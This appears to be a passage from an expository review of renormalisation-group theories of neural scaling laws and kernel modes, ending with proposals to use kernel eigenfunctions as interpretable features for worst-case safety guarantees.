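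All this assumes that the modes behave like independent Gaussian variables over the inputs. In general, a removed mode may be large at the same inputs as a remaining mode, and the extra noise then varies between inputs. Jefferson and colleagues tested a small case with one Gaussian input variable $x$ and a kernel with two modes, $x$ and $x^2-1$. The target was $x^5-10x^3+15x$, which is uncorrelated with both, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. But the removed mode $x^2-1$ is large when $x$ is far from zero, so the regression gives those inputs less weight, and without them the target has a downward slope. The RG calculation predicts a slope of $-120\lambda_2/T$ times the learned fraction of the linear mode, where $\lambda_2$ is the eigenvalue of the removed mode. With $T=400$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$, the slope is at most $0.03$ in magnitude. Averages over many training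 sets of 100 examples showed the trend. The effect is tiny because the derivation needs $\lambda_2$ to be much smaller than $T$.

### Adding an interaction and rescaling

Jefferson and colleagues start from an infinitely wide network, which is a free theory. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a weak fourth-order term of strength $U$ and give a probability proportional to $e^{-S}$ to each function, with

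$$S=\frac12\sum_k\frac{f_k^2}{\lambda_k}+\frac{P}{2T}\sum_k(f_k-y_k)^2+PU\Big[\sum_k(f_k-y_k)^2\Big]^2 .$$

If $a=1$, the first term is proportional to $k^2f_k^2$, the usual energy of a wave with wave number $k$. The second term pulls the output towards the target and dominates below $k_P$. Above $k_P$ the first term dominates, and the modes fluctuate much as they do in a random network. The third term represents anything that makes the network slightly non-Gaussian, such as finite width, a loss other than the squared error or a finite learning rate. In physics, very different causes often produce the same leading term with different strengths, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues expect the same here. Unlike a fourth-order term in an ordinary field theory, which acts at a single point in space, this one couples every mode to every other mode, in pairs.

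An RG step has two parts. The first removes the modes from $\Lambda/\ell$ to $\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is the last mode and $\ell$ is a number above 1. The second relabels mode $k$ as $\ell k$, so that the last mode is again $\Lambda$, and rescales the $f_k$ so that the first term of $S$ keeps its original form. This rescaling, which Jefferson and colleagues did not do, lets us compare the other terms before and after the step. As in the flow through layers, a term that grows is relevant and one that shrinks is irrelevant.

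Suppose $a=1$ and the step removes the top nine tenths of the modes, so $\ell=10$. The strength of the fit, $P/T$, grows by a factor of $\ell^{1+a}=100$. This growth comes only from relabelling the modes, which moves the boundary from mode 100 to mode 1,000 on the stretched list.

The fourth-order term also grows, but its parts grow at different rates. Stretching the list leaves gaps, since modes that were one step apart are now $\ell$ steps apart. The mean error varies smoothly along the list, so a sum over it behaves like an integral and the gaps do not matter. Fluctuations of different modes are independent, so each mode correlates only with itself, and any effect that passes through these correlations is smaller by a factor of $\ell$.

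Let the target also follow a power law, $y_k^2\propto k^{-(1+b)}$. Peraza Coppola and colleagues concentrate on the case $b=a+1$, where the same term grows like $\ell^{2a+2}$ through the mean errors and like $\ell^{2a+1}$ through the fluctuations. For $a=1$ and $\ell=10$, these are factors of 10,000 and 1,000. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the scaling dimension, the single exponent of ordinary RG, with a scaling interval, here from $2a+1$ to $2a+2$. A term is strictly relevant if its whole interval is positive and strictly irrelevant if its whole interval is negative. Terms with more pairs of modes have wider intervals. For example, the interval for the cube of a sum over squares has width 2.

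Removing modes also has a direct effect on the remaining ones. Write $r$ for the strength of the fit, which starts at $P/T$, and $m$ and $v$ for the mean error and the variance of the mode at the cutoff. For $b=a+1$ the flow equations are

$$\ell\frac{dr}{d\ell}=(1+a)\,r+4\Lambda PU\Big[m^2+\frac v\ell\Big],$$

$$\ell\frac{dU}{d\ell}=2(1+a)\,U-2\Lambda PU^2\Big[v\,m^2+\frac{v^2}{\ell}\Big].$$

The first term on each right-hand side comes from rescaling the list of modes, and the second from the mode just integrated out. An error in an unlearned mode enlarges the square bracket in $S$, which increases the penalty on errors in all the other modes. The network therefore fits its learnable modes more tightly, as if the ridge were smaller. In the theory of Jefferson and colleagues, by contrast, the ridge increases because the unlearned modes act only as noise.

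The factor $1/\ell$ comes from the gaps. Because of this factor, the equations change along the flow and have no fixed point of the Wilson–Fisher kind, which governs ordinary magnets at their critical temperature. The equations also omit a sixth-order term that the flow generates, on the grounds that it is of order $U^2$.

### A Gaussian fixed point at large $P$

The flow ends at $k_P$ because the data hold the modes below it near their targets. More data raise $k_P$ and leave fewer modes to remove, so $U$ grows less. Two networks with different values of $U$ may behave differently at small $P$, but both approach ordinary Gaussian process regression as $P$ increases. Peraza Coppola and colleagues describe this as a Gaussian fixed point and compare it with asymptotic freedom, the weakening of the forces between quarks at high energies.

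The fixed point determines the learning curve at large $P$. The unlearned modes contribute about $k_P^{-b}$ to the squared error of the mean prediction and $k_P^{-a}$ to the variance. Substituting the formula for $k_P$ turns these into powers of $P$. The interaction adds corrections that fall faster:

| Part of the loss | Falls like $P$ to the power | With $a=0.2$, $b=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, free theory | $-a/(1+a)$ | $-0.17$ |
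| Error of the mean, free theory | $-b/(1+a)$ | $-0.25$ |
| Corrections of order $U$ | $-2a/(1+a)$, $-(a+b)/(1+a)$, $-2b/(1+a)$ | $-0.33$, $-0.42$, $-0.50$ |

In this example the largest correction shrinks only as $P^{-1/6}$ relative to the leading term, so reducing its relative size tenfold takes a million times more data. A learning curve measured over any practical range could therefore look like a power law but have a different exponent from the leading term. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also warn that the corrections may be significant at any realistic $P$.

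They checked the flow equations against Langevin sampling of a regression problem with the exponents in the table and $U=0.05$, in runs of 50 million steps. The predicted mean error and variance of each mode agreed well with the samples, and more closely than those of the free theory or a first-order correction in $U$. The remaining deviations were near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes, where fluctuations matter most. In a second test, they used the flow equations to find values of $T$ and $U$ at which a problem with 500 examples reproduced the errors of one with 1,000, a simple form of hyperparameter transfer. They also compared a closed formula for the learning curve with the numerical solution of the flow equations. The two agree above about a million examples, which checks the algebra but does not show that sampled networks follow the curve.

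The fixed point depends on $U$ staying constant as $P$ grows, which may be wrong at finite width. The prior of a linear network with one hidden layer contains a fourth-order term proportional to $\frac1N\big(\sum_kf_k^2/\lambda_k\big)^2$. Each inverse eigenvalue lowers the exponent by $1+a$, so the same counting gives a scaling interval from $-1$ to 0, and the effect on the learnable modes is of order $k_P/N$, which grows with the amount of data. This agrees with theories of the proportional regime, in which the number of patterns learned per neuron controls how far a network departs from its infinite-width limit. The claim that the theory approaches a Gaussian process at large $P$ therefore seems safer for small changes to the loss than for narrow networks.

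### What this explains about scaling laws

The loss of large models falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, the size of the model and the computing used in training, and the exponents are fairly insensitive to the details of the architecture. The mode theories offer an explanation for the data part. If the kernel's eigenvalues and the target both follow power laws, so does the error, and a weak interaction changes the curve without changing its final slope. But the exponents $a$ and $b$ are inputs, and the theory doesn't explain why photographs or text should produce them. It also explains less about the dependence on model size and computing.

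The theory also rests on strong assumptions. The ridge has to be large, and in that limit the predicted training and test errors are identical, so the theory can't describe overfitting. The interaction has to be weak, and products of pairs of modes have to be nearly uncorrelated, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues checked on data. A network that learns features strongly may leave this regime. Bordelon, Alexander Atanasov and Pehlevan found that feature learning in two-layer linear networks changes how fast the error falls with training time when $b$ is negative, meaning that much of the target's strength is in the fine modes. The Gaussian fixed point becomes unstable for the same values of $b$, so the two results are consistent.

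*Renormalizable Spectral-Shell Dynamics as the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* (Zhang, 2025) applies similar ideas to gradient descent and tries to include feature learning from the start. The error evolves under the neural tangent kernel, whose eigenvectors rotate as the features change. Zhang groups the modes into shells, with the eigenvalues in each shell a fixed factor larger than those in the shell below, and tracks the squared error in each shell. Rotation within a shell moves error between its modes without changing their total, so the total changes only through learning, which reduces it, or through exchange with other shells.

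The result is exact up to that point. Zhang then derives the scaling laws by assuming that the exchange reduces to a controlled flow across the shell boundaries, and that this flow follows a power law. If there is no flow between shells, the theory reduces to training with a fixed kernel. Zhang's theory covers more kinds of training than that of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, but it assumes a power law at a later stage, where it is harder to measure.

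### Kernel modes as features

Researchers in AI interpretability, who try to work out what a network's internal activations represent, have become interested in these ideas. *Opportunity Space* (Greenspan, 2025) sets out a programme on renormalisation for AI safety, developed with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira. An earlier forum post, *Renormalization Redux*, lists research questions under the label "wildly speculative". It also cautions that RG results on handwritten digits are unlikely to carry over to much larger models, because Gaussian methods can already learn the digits.

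The fullest version of the proposal is *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. The most popular current tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activations into a large dictionary of directions, of which only a few are active at a time. The result depends on the dictionary's size, so a single direction for "scientist" in a small dictionary may split into separate directions for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to an RG flow, in which features that look the same at a coarse resolution separate at a finer one, but they expect the right scale to be more complicated than a single setting. They propose treating the eigenfunctions of a kernel as candidate features, ranking them by eigenvalue and choosing a cutoff. They would then try to prove that changes confined to the discarded features cannot alter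 a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount, a property physicists call separation of scales.

They propose to build a toy model that shows how features at different scales combine, and a general tool that extracts such features from real networks. Neither existed when the paper came out in February 2026. They also acknowledge that the chosen ordering may not match the network's own, that the cutoff may be in the wrong place, and that a feature may be "dangerously irrelevant", a physicists' term for something that shrinks at every step of the flow but still affects the large-scale behaviour.

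The best evidence so far that kernel modes correspond to meaningful features comes from *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025). Lin calculated the neural tangent kernel of individual trained networks and examined its strongest modes. In two small networks that had learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face), these modes lined up with the sine and cosine patterns the networks use to add. The alignment changed fastest around the onset of grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy. In Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, the strongest modes on a set of children's stories matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than an equal number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

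Lin's results concern the strongest modes, but a safety guarantee would be about the weak ones. Eigenvalues are averages over the data, so a mode with a small eigenvalue matters little on typical inputs but may still matter on some. In the two-mode example of Jefferson and colleagues, the square of $x^2-1$ at $x=5$ is about 290 times its average. Fewer than one input in a million is larger than 5 in absolute value, but someone trying to make a network misbehave could choose such an input deliberately. A worst-case guarantee would therefore need a bound on the size of each discarded mode as well as a small eigenvalue.
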